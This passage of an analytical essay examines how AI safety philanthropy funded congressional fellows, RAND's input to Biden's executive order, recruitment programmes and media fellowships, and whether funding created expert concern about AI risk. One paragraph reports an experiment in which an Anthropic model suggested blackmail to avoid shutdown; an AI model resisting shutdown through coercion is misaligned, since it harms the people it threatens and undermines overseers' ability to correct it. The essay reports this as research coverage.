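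The critics Politico quoted worried more about Congress's attention than about hiring rules. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said there was a sense on Capitol Hill that "we get one shot" before Congress loses interest. If he is right, fellows who put extinction on the agenda could displace work on bias or privacy, even if everything they told senators was true.

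Raji also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both, and Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw its AI governance work, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Levine replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that rules for the most powerful models would mostly burden rich firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition makes it harder to believe that Horizon existed to push for licensing on Anthropic's behalf, though executives at one company can disagree, and a company can privately welcome a rule it criticises in public.

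A few days after Politico's investigation, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Her article took its facts about the fellows from Politico, so it isn't independent evidence. "Covertly" is too strong, because Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. Still, a visitor to a senator's office could not easily have known who ultimately paid the fellow.

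### Horizon's donors, size and retention

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its original funder. For 2023, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and $140,000 from everyone else, which means the couple's foundation supplied about 99 percent of the recorded funding. The database may be missing some gifts, and the grant was probably meant to cover several years. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, and at that rate $11.8 million would last more than four years.

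The year before, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation had given $6.5 million. It passes on money for rich clients, so its name in the records doesn't identify the original donor. Horizon truthfully told a reporter in 2025 that it had "many donors", but one of them could have paid for almost everything.

That reporter worked for the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. If each went to a different office, that is 15 of 535 voting members, or just under 3 percent. The figure understates Horizon's access, because a few of those members led the work on AI. But the programme is hard to call partisan, since it placed fellows with both parties and the conservative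 Heritage Foundation had also taken one.

Horizon's 2025 class of 27 fellows was its largest up to that time, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). According to the July 2026 advertisement at Binghamton, new fellows would join a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni. Not all of them work on AI, since the programme also covers biotechnology and other technologies.

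The retention figures come from Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when the programme had placed more than 50 people, reported that every fellow had found a post and that all those who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Many of them might have ended up there without Horizon, because it selects people who are likely to stay. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he needed people who would accept government salaries in the long run. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but the fellows it interviewed all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

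This is some evidence that the fellowship created policy careers, but not that it made anyone more worried about AI. An anonymous person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. That is weak evidence because the source was friendly to Horizon, but the Examiner also noted that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

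### RAND and President Biden's executive order

RAND, a large think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, is an example of how donor-funded experts can influence policy without working in Congress. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown think tank that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. He later joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, in a role that RAND described as financially disinterested. He also served for a time on Horizon's advisory board.

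In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave $10 million for work on biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. On April 19 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by another technology billionaire, with a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients of the email to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final.

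Alstott had a full proposal in the same month as the first grant, so the grant probably did not give him the idea. It could still have paid for time to develop and promote the proposal.

Matheny then testified publicly before the House Science Committee in June 2023, and Alstott before a Senate subcommittee that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it reinforced a fear he already had.

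In October, according to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30. Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

Politico reported in December that RAND had been a driving force behind these reporting rules. RAND's spokesman said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Politico, RAND staff had also supplied "substantial" written drafts. Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's account in a 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. An unnamed AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation called RAND's role an "influence operation" because it had proposed the provisions itself instead of helping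 officials draft their own. At an all-hands meeting in October, a RAND employee worried that the link to Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*.

Supplying draft text is much better evidence of influence than attending a meeting. Cruz also pointed out in his letter that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably written much of it, so he may have been recommending ideas that were already in the draft.

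It is harder to say how much of RAND's influence came from Open Philanthropy's money. Two former White House officials could probably have got a hearing there without it, and RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Cruz asked for information that would have been more useful than what he had, namely the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order and everyone there whose pay came partly from another organisation. If the same people appeared on both lists, the money would at least have helped pay for the work.

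The order also required less than Matheny and Alstott wanted, because it imposed a duty to report, which is much weaker than a licensing requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Congress pushes back

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They complained that NIST planned to award research grants without announcing a competition. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned grant for RAND. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

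The legislators also criticised the research itself, writing that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree about basic definitions. So they were questioning whether the people with access deserved to be treated as experts. A letter from politicians is weak evidence about the quality of science, but Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited it in arguing that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity.

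The committee also employed a Horizon AI fellow that autumn. A spokesperson told Politico in October that the fellow worked under policy staff to advance the committee's own priorities. Two months later, its leaders rebuked the fellow's wider field in a letter and questioned a grant process that might have benefited another recipient of Open Philanthropy's money. This suggests that placing a funded fellow with a committee does not guarantee its support, but it is only one case, and the fellow may have had no part in the letter or may have agreed with it.

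Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND was more hostile and less careful. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Alongside his questions about AI, he accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

Cruz also wrote to federal agencies, claiming that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" through fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported these letters, but cautioned that officials' ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions. In the same year, Cruz opened an inquiry into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Such inquiries show that a powerful senator was suspicious,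 but they would be evidence about the experts only if the answers revealed what funders had asked for or received.

### The same arrangement under other sponsors

When Politico questioned them, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress. One is TechCongress, which former congressional aide Travis Moore modelled on a fellowship for medical professionals. It has placed 140 people in 11 years, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Moore says two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or non-profit work.

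In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Congress. This is a more direct conflict of interest than Horizon's, because the companies sell products that the fellows may help to regulate, while Moskovitz had promised to give away any profit from his investment in Anthropic.

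Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, indirectly funded staff in the executive branch. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, describes how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked in the White House science office, where he became chief of staff. The initiative had similar arrangements for other staff. Schmidt was also heavily invested in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook". However, Schmidt's philanthropy now funds AI safety research too, so the two networks are not clear opposites.

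Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative group, trains people who already work for Congress or the administration, and that a related network for senior policymakers includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The programme may influence what participants think even though it doesn't pay their salaries, much as Manne's course influenced judges.

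The defenders are therefore right that Horizon's method is common in Washington. The method may still do harm, but its prevalence suggests a cause other than effective altruism. In the 1990s Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Founders Pledge quotes Cruz himself as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he saw privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, but asked why Congress relied on outsiders for expertise when it could "just hire it itself".

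Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said that congressional staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and give no other direction. A fellow in such an office could strongly influence what the boss decides to do, since the earlier calculations suggested that one source matters most to a listener who has few others. But if the fellow left, a company's lobbyists might advise the office instead. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, describes company briefings as filling this gap. We should therefore compare a funded fellow with whoever would otherwise have advised the office, which may well have been a company with products to sell.

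### What anyone has traced to a fellow

A person has access if they are in a position to be heard, and influence if a decision would have been different without them. Expert standing is separate from both, because a junior aide can change a bill without anyone considering them an expert. The table sorts the most specific claims in the reporting.

| Event or document | The funded person's reported part | What this supports |
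|---|---|---|
| Senate AI forum, September 2023 | Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows in a meeting closed to the public | Access |
| Blumenthal's licensing plan | A fellow worked in his office, but a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow helped with the plan | Access |
| GAIN AI Act, August 2025, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones | Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had hosted a fellow, but his office did not say whether the fellow helped | Access |
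| Work on export controls at a House committee and the Commerce Department | Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow supporting the controls and another researching them | Participation, with no specific decision identified |
| A 2020 report on competition in digital markets | A TechCongress fellow says she helped write it | Some influence on the text |
| Biden's executive order | RAND staff, who were not placement fellows, reportedly supplied drafts | Influence on the text |

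The GAIN AI Act comes closest to supporting the case made by Horizon's critics. Banks introduced the bill, which concerns chip sales, after taking a Horizon fellow, and many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China. During the fellow's placement, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. But many national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons, as the Examiner noted. Banks may also have wanted a fellow because he already planned to work on chips.

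The same problem affects Politico's findings about Schumer's partners. Senators who lead on AI are most likely to want an AI specialist, so we would expect to find fellows in their offices even if the fellows changed nothing.

Victoria Houed, the TechCongress fellow who worked on the competition report, described a fellow's influence to Roll Call in modest terms, saying she had learned that a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas". Spokespeople for Heinrich and Blumenthal also said the senators made their own decisions. Offices have an obvious reason to say this, but a fellow does need a senator's agreement to get anything into a bill.

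Because the fellow and the office must both agree to a placement, some offices presumably interview fellows and don't get one. A researcher could compare the bills, amendments and hearing questots from these offices with those from offices that hosted a fellow, before and after the placement started or would have started. If the hosts' focus shifted further towards catastrophic risks, that would be decent evidence of influence.

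The small number of placements would make the result uncertain. If, for example, 6 of 15 offices with a fellow introduced a bill on catastrophic risk, compared with 3 of 15 without one, the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the committees and agencies that hosted fellows would help, as would reading drafts and emails that show who proposed each clause.

Horizon's first fellows were just beginning their policy careers in 2023, and people usually gain standing as experts later in their careers. A congressional aide rarely speaks in public, but the post is a credential. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and both fellows in the export-control profiles received offers to stay in government. In ten years, some former fellows may testify as experts. By then they will know a great deal about how government handles AI. That is real expertise that donors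 helped produce, though it won't necessarily make them better at forecasting catastrophe.

Grants to think tanks can have an effect sooner because the recipients are often already established. In 2020 Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically to Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who has since advocated licensing advanced AI. We would need to know what he thought before 2020 to tell whether the grant changed his mind, helped him develop a view he already held or merely gave him more time to write.

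## Surveys and fieldwork on whom the training programmes recruit and change

Paul Scharre was an established analyst when Open Philanthropy made its grant, but most of the people AI safety donors train are much younger. The foundation used to call the team that recruits them "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the team mainly looks for people who are, or could become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". A team member wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

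The reasoning behind this spending is that someone who recruits an equally talented friend roughly doubles their lifetime impact. *Now what?*, a post for would-be recruiters, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

The Coefficient grantmaker claims past recruitment and training have had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. This is awkward for defenders who say donors merely funded people on merit. Either the programmes changed many careers and the critics are at least partly right, or they changed few and the donors wasted much of their money.

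### From campus group to job

People often enter AI safety through a book or a student group. Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people, during his first week at university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work and now runs Apollo Research. Gabriel Wu received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, as a new student at Harvard, where seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. He later led the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group, and now works at OpenAI.

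The next step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, which grew out of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports what 61 people planned to do after that course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. The others could still depend on donors, who pay for many of the fellowships.

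80,000 Hours, a non-profit, helps people decide whether to go further by giving career advice through its website, podcast and personal calls. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours Marketing* (2023) announced $2.4 million for the non-profit's marketing and advertising alone. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy also recommended $441,000 for student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology.

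After that, some people apply for a research fellowship such as MATS, which was started by full-time Stanford students and pairs trainees with experienced researchers. Fellows then go to non-profits such as Redwood and METR, the safety teams of AI companies, or public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Others enter government through placements like Horizon's.

Experienced professionals find it harder to enter AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Students are more likely than, say, a 40-year-old lawyer to form their reputation and opinions inside the field, so a path that favours students gives donors more chance to shape what its future experts think.

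### What the donor's surveys found

In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on long-term risks or were likely to. The first survey was by invitation and had 217 respondents, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. The foundation mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20.

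The foundation asked respondents which of 34 organisations, writers, groups and discussion sites had most increased the good they expected to do. Organisations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit, written work 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 percent. On one measure that also included conversations with specific people, those people got about 30 percent and organisations only 40. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40 to 55 percent of the credit for groups.

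In 2023 the foundation asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. The table shows some of the influences they named.

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
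| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The 60 percent is the share of respondents who named a funded programme, not the programmes' share of the influence. If each of those people named one funded programme and three other things, such as a partner or their own curiosity, the programmes made up only 15 percent of everything respondents listed. Six writers (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Bostrom, Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander) got 101 mentions between them, more than the university groups did.

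The results are also old. They mostly cover influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. The grantmaker thinks people now more often encounter AI safety directly.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had about ten times as many respondents as the foundation's survey that year and was not limited to invitees, but its results were broadly similar. When asked what had most helped them do good, 38.7 percent of respondents chose personal contacts, 37.1 percent the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6 percent effective altruism groups. So the prominence of 80,000 Hours and the groups is not due only to the foundation's choice of whom to survey.

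### Why the answers can't establish creation

Rose described the 2020 survey as "primarily data about success stories", because it missed nearly everyone who considered this work and then did something else. Suppose ten of a university group's 200 members go into AI safety and credit the group. If eight of 200 similar students at a university without a group also go into AI safety, the group made the difference for only two people, though a survey of the ten would make it look responsible for all of them.

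People are also poor judges of what they would have done if their lives had gone differently. The foundation surveying them was paying for many of the programmes and might one day pay the respondents themselves. It acknowledges that this may have put its programmes in their minds, and that some of their names came from organisations that do this kind of recruiting. It tries to correct for these problems when it uses the data.

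Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In 2022, 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users, and 61 percent said it was the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. In the donor's survey a year later, only 20 percent of respondents put it among their top four influences of any kind. The two surveys also asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* nevertheless cites the donor's survey to argue that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without such programmes. That may be true, but a survey of people who entered the field can't show it, and 80,000 Hours benefits if readers believe the claim.

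The surveys could also miss some of the programmes' influence. Someone whose friend talked them into AI safety will probably name the friend, even if the friend learned the arguments at a funded workshop.

If MATS has more good applicants than places, it could run a much better test by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. It would ask both groups how dangerous they think AI is, then ask again two years later. If 80 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second were then working on AI safety, MATS would have raised the share by about 10 percentage points. Comparing how the two groups' answers changed would show whether it had also affected their opinions. The donor's surveys can't separate these effects, since a programme can lead someone to take a job in AI safety without making them any more worried.

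### What some of the recruits say

The grantmaker also asked nine people doing work she or he rated highly how they had come to do it. Because the nine were deliberately chosen, their accounts can't show how common any experience is, but they do show several ways a programme can matter.

| Person and current job | Before the programme | What changed, in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Had been preparing for AI safety work for years | A grant removed his financial worries, and MATS gave him time to develop a plan and find colleagues |
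| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | Thought superintelligence would be frightening but distant | A student group helped convince him to work on it, and an internship led to his job |
| Catherine Brewer, Coefficient Giving | Already interested in effective altruism | Friends from a student group made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" | Career advice and internships convinced him it was a realistic job |
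| Aric Floyd, video presenter | Had come to effective altruism through charity | A workshop on AI risk persuaded him that he should do something about it |

Hobbhahn was already worried, so his case looks like selection followed by practical help. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Nanda's case looks more like the creation of a career, although he had known about the subject since he was 14. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, thinks that he would probably have entered the field anyway but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

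Floyd comes closest to the critics' idea of a created believer. The 2022 workshop spent an amount per participant that he called "kind of absurd", and he took this as a sign that it was worth his while to think about AI risk. The spending itself helped persuade him, apart from any argument he heard there. But he left less convinced that theoretical research was the right response, so he hadn't simply adopted the views of the people around him.

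A comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* also supports the idea that programmes create careers. The commenter, who disagreed with 80,000 Hours about the importance of AI and had no reason to flatter it, had friends who left "very promising career paths" after hearing that they could do more good in AI safety. The commenter also blamed 80,000 Hours for many of the effective altruists who now make AI more capable, an outcome that a donor worried about AI would hardly have wanted.

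According to the grantmaker, programmes and events can have a sizable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing reaches few people. This may be because meeting people in the field changes careers more than hearing its arguments does. Friends also steer people into many respectable professions. But if friendship draws people in equally well whether the field's arguments are right or wrong, an outsider can learn little about AI from the field's growth.

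### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the AI safety field as critics of it. Ahmed said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by looking at who was doing AI safety work with support from the FTX Future Fund. Their resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The researchers analysed the field's online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions for ideas.

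They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring the community's ideas into the wider debate. On the podcast, Ahmed described a common reading list that included *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and recruits who had mostly studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy. Members often publish in online forums without peer review and build on one another's work quickly.

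The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the forums. Wu and others gave Coefficient similar accounts of themselves, so critics and participants largely agree on the path.

People who read the same books at 19 and later rely on the same forums may well miss the same objections, even if no donor chose them for their views.

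Ahmed and colleagues described a community without comparing its members with similar people outside it, so they could not measure how much its culture changes anyone's mind. Starting with FTX's grants also risks making the community look more united than it is, since FTX chose people whose interests overlapped with its own. The paper deliberately leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so we can't tell from it whether AI safety is unusually closed. Economists, for example, also share textbooks and argue mostly with one another. A separate network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile connections between AI safety and AI ethics, but that finding applies equally to both fields.

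Ahmed told Overthink that these ideas would not have caught the public's attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. But she also called the public release of ChatGPT the main thing that happened, and mentioned a great deal of volunteer work. Her study can't separate these causes. She also has a point of view, and considers the ChatGPT release a "marketing stunt". *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the introduction to the First Monday issue argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Readers who discount the donor's surveys because of who ran them should take these views into account too.

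### Does the money discourage dissent?

People who rely on a few donors for training, a first job and the next grant have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. A pseudonymous outsider raised this problem about Sam Bankman-Fried in August 2022, ten weeks before FTX collapsed, in an essay for a contest that rewarded criticism of effective altruism. The essay argued that relying on him gave people in the movement a reason to protect his reputation and censor themselves. 80,000 Hours had held him up as an example and, as far as the writer could find, nobody in the movement had described his donations as a conflict of interest.

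The essay didn't win a prize, but one of the contest's panellists singled it out and agreed that depending on a few sources of money was an important risk to the community's culture and thinking. A reader replied that any source of money brings conflicts, and that many small donors, for example, would reward whatever looks good to people who aren't paying close attention.

Others inside the field have related worries. A post for organisers of AI safety programmes, first drafted in December 2022, warned that some participants might believe AI risk was important without fully understanding why or having faced strong counterarguments. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, said he saw a risk that many people in the movement are "too cozy with AI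 companies" to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

It is hard to find out how often people stay silent. Respondents to the 2020 survey were willing to tell Open Philanthropy about bad experiences, particularly with organisations linked to the rationalists, a neighbouring movement concerned with clear thinking. But criticising another grantee to a donor is much safer than criticising the donor. Someone who hands out no grants could survey people anonymously about whether they had ever withheld an opinion for fear of losing funding. Without such evidence, the worry is plausible but rests mostly on incentives and anecdotes.

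### Paying journalists and video creators

Coefficient's capacity-building team also funds people whose job is to reach the public. One of its biggest grantees is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries while they work at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Tarbell had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million, and the EA Infrastructure Fund had also contributed.

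The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and complained that the fellows often amplified their sponsors' concerns. AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. But the fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy that data centres use, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to fears of extinction. Some stories were favourable to AI. The Examiner noted that negative headlines attract more readers, so editors might have wanted similar stories from anyone.

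Tarbell replied that it keeps strict editorial independence from its donors and that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy". It says it chooses fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology, and the outlets fact-check their work as usual. When the fellow at NBC wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

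These safeguards make it harder for a donor to dictate a story, but they can't remove the effect of paying for a reporter who covers only AI. NBC announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom that is cutting staff may cover a subject because someone else will pay for it. A researcher could test whether the fellows also slant their coverage by hiding the bylines and comparing their articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets.

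The Frame Fellowship supports experienced video and social media creators for eight weeks. When the Inquirer visited, the programme had about a dozen participants, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. During the programme, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. They could cover job losses as well as catastrophe, and were free to reach their own conclusions. The newspaper did not identify Frame's sponsors. The Future of Life Institute has separately funded 30 AI safety content projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

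Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Janet Oganah, who makes videos about work, told the Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Her audience is about 70 percent women and includes many people in the African diaspora. In her view, the fellowship could bring different people into the discussion as well as spread an existing message.

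The advice at Frame's closing event also showed how a message can change as it spreads. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber on the panel, described a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to the most alarming detail, which appeared deep in the paper. It then drew 10 million views.

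Sponsorship doesn't necessarily change a creator's opinion. The campaign group ControlAI paid for an episode of Hank Green's science show that drew 1.8 million views. Green told the Inquirer that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. The public may also be hard to persuade. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers now working on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible worries about AI.

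### Selection first, with some creation

The training programmes seem mainly to select people who are already curious about AI risk. These students choose to join a group or course, and the fellowships then choose among those who apply. The programmes give participants time, contacts and jobs, which makes them more productive and more likely to stay.

The programmes have probably created some careers too. Suppose that half of the people who credited a funded programme in 2023 would have entered the field anyway, as Hazell thinks he would have. Then 30 percent of respondents would not have entered it without the programmes. That share is a guess, and it may well be lower among everyone who works on AI safety, because the donor drew some of its sample from the programmes. But even 10 percent would be substantial in such a small field.

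There is much less evidence that the programmes created the recruits' beliefs. Floyd did change his mind at a workshop, but Hobbhahn and Kaufman were worried about AI before anyone trained them. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, credits *The Precipice* with convincing him. Donors can also influence people through books, if a group they fund hands them out, but the reader still has to find the argument convincing.

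The money for journalists and video creators mostly pays to spread existing ideas to more people. None of these programmes can explain the standing of experts who were already professors when the first student groups met.

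## Whether concern came before the money

People feared that machines might escape human control long before any organisation paid anyone to study the risk. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that he expected thinking machines to overtake human abilities quickly and, at some stage, to take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who can't interrupt a machine had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

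So donors didn't invent the idea, but they may have determined how many people took it up, because an idea can be in print for decades while hardly anyone works on it. Better evidence comes from the careers of living experts and from surveys of researchers whom no donor chose.

### Nine careers

The table covers nine people whom journalists or critics of the donors often present as authorities on existential risk. It deliberately includes both people who were eminent before the donors arrived and people who made their names in funded organisations, so the number of each can't be used to draw conclusions about the field as a whole. A warning counts only if the person suggested in public that AI might escape control or cause a global catastrophe. The last date is that of the earliest known funding, though there may have been earlier private gifts.

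| Person | Recognition outside AI safety | First clear public warning | First known money from a safety donor | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural network research from the 1980s; 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize | 2023 | None known | Neither creation nor selection |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning research; 2018 Turing Award | 2023 | 2017, a grant to his institute | Amplification, from 2025 |
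| Stuart Russell | Co-author of the standard AI textbook, 1995 | 2014 | 2015, a research grant | Selection and amplification |
| Max Tegmark | Cosmology, from the 1990s | 2014 | 2014, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he co-founded | Amplification |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, including a 2003 paper arguing that we may live in a simulation | 2002 | 2015, a research grant | Selection and amplification |
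| Paul Christiano | Prize-winning paper on algorithms, 2011 | Early 2010s | 2015, a research grant | Selection |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | Early 2000s | 2000, for an institute meant to hasten AI | Creation of a career, but not of the view |
| Dan Hendrycks | Machine-learning methods, from 2016 | 2021 | 2020, a doctoral fellowship | Partly creation of a career |
| Ajeya Cotra | None | 2020 | 2016, as an employee of Open Philanthropy | Creation or selection |

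Hinton's case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that money created the experts. When he left Google in 2023, decades after his most famous work, he said he had changed his mind because digital systems might learn better than brains, since many copies of a system can pool what each has learned. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

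The timing of Bengio's funding fits the critics' case better, since the money came six years before his warning, but it is an unlikely cause of his opinion. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research in Montreal. Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal got $1.6 million, and two professors at McGill University got the rest. That same year the Canadian government committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy, with Bengio's institute, Mila, as one of three main beneficiaries. Open Philanthropy's grant was small by comparison, and its four-year term ended before Bengio gave his warning.

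Later funding helped Bengio more. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from backers including FLI, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. He was already convinced of the danger by then, and the donors gave him staff and an organisation to speak for.

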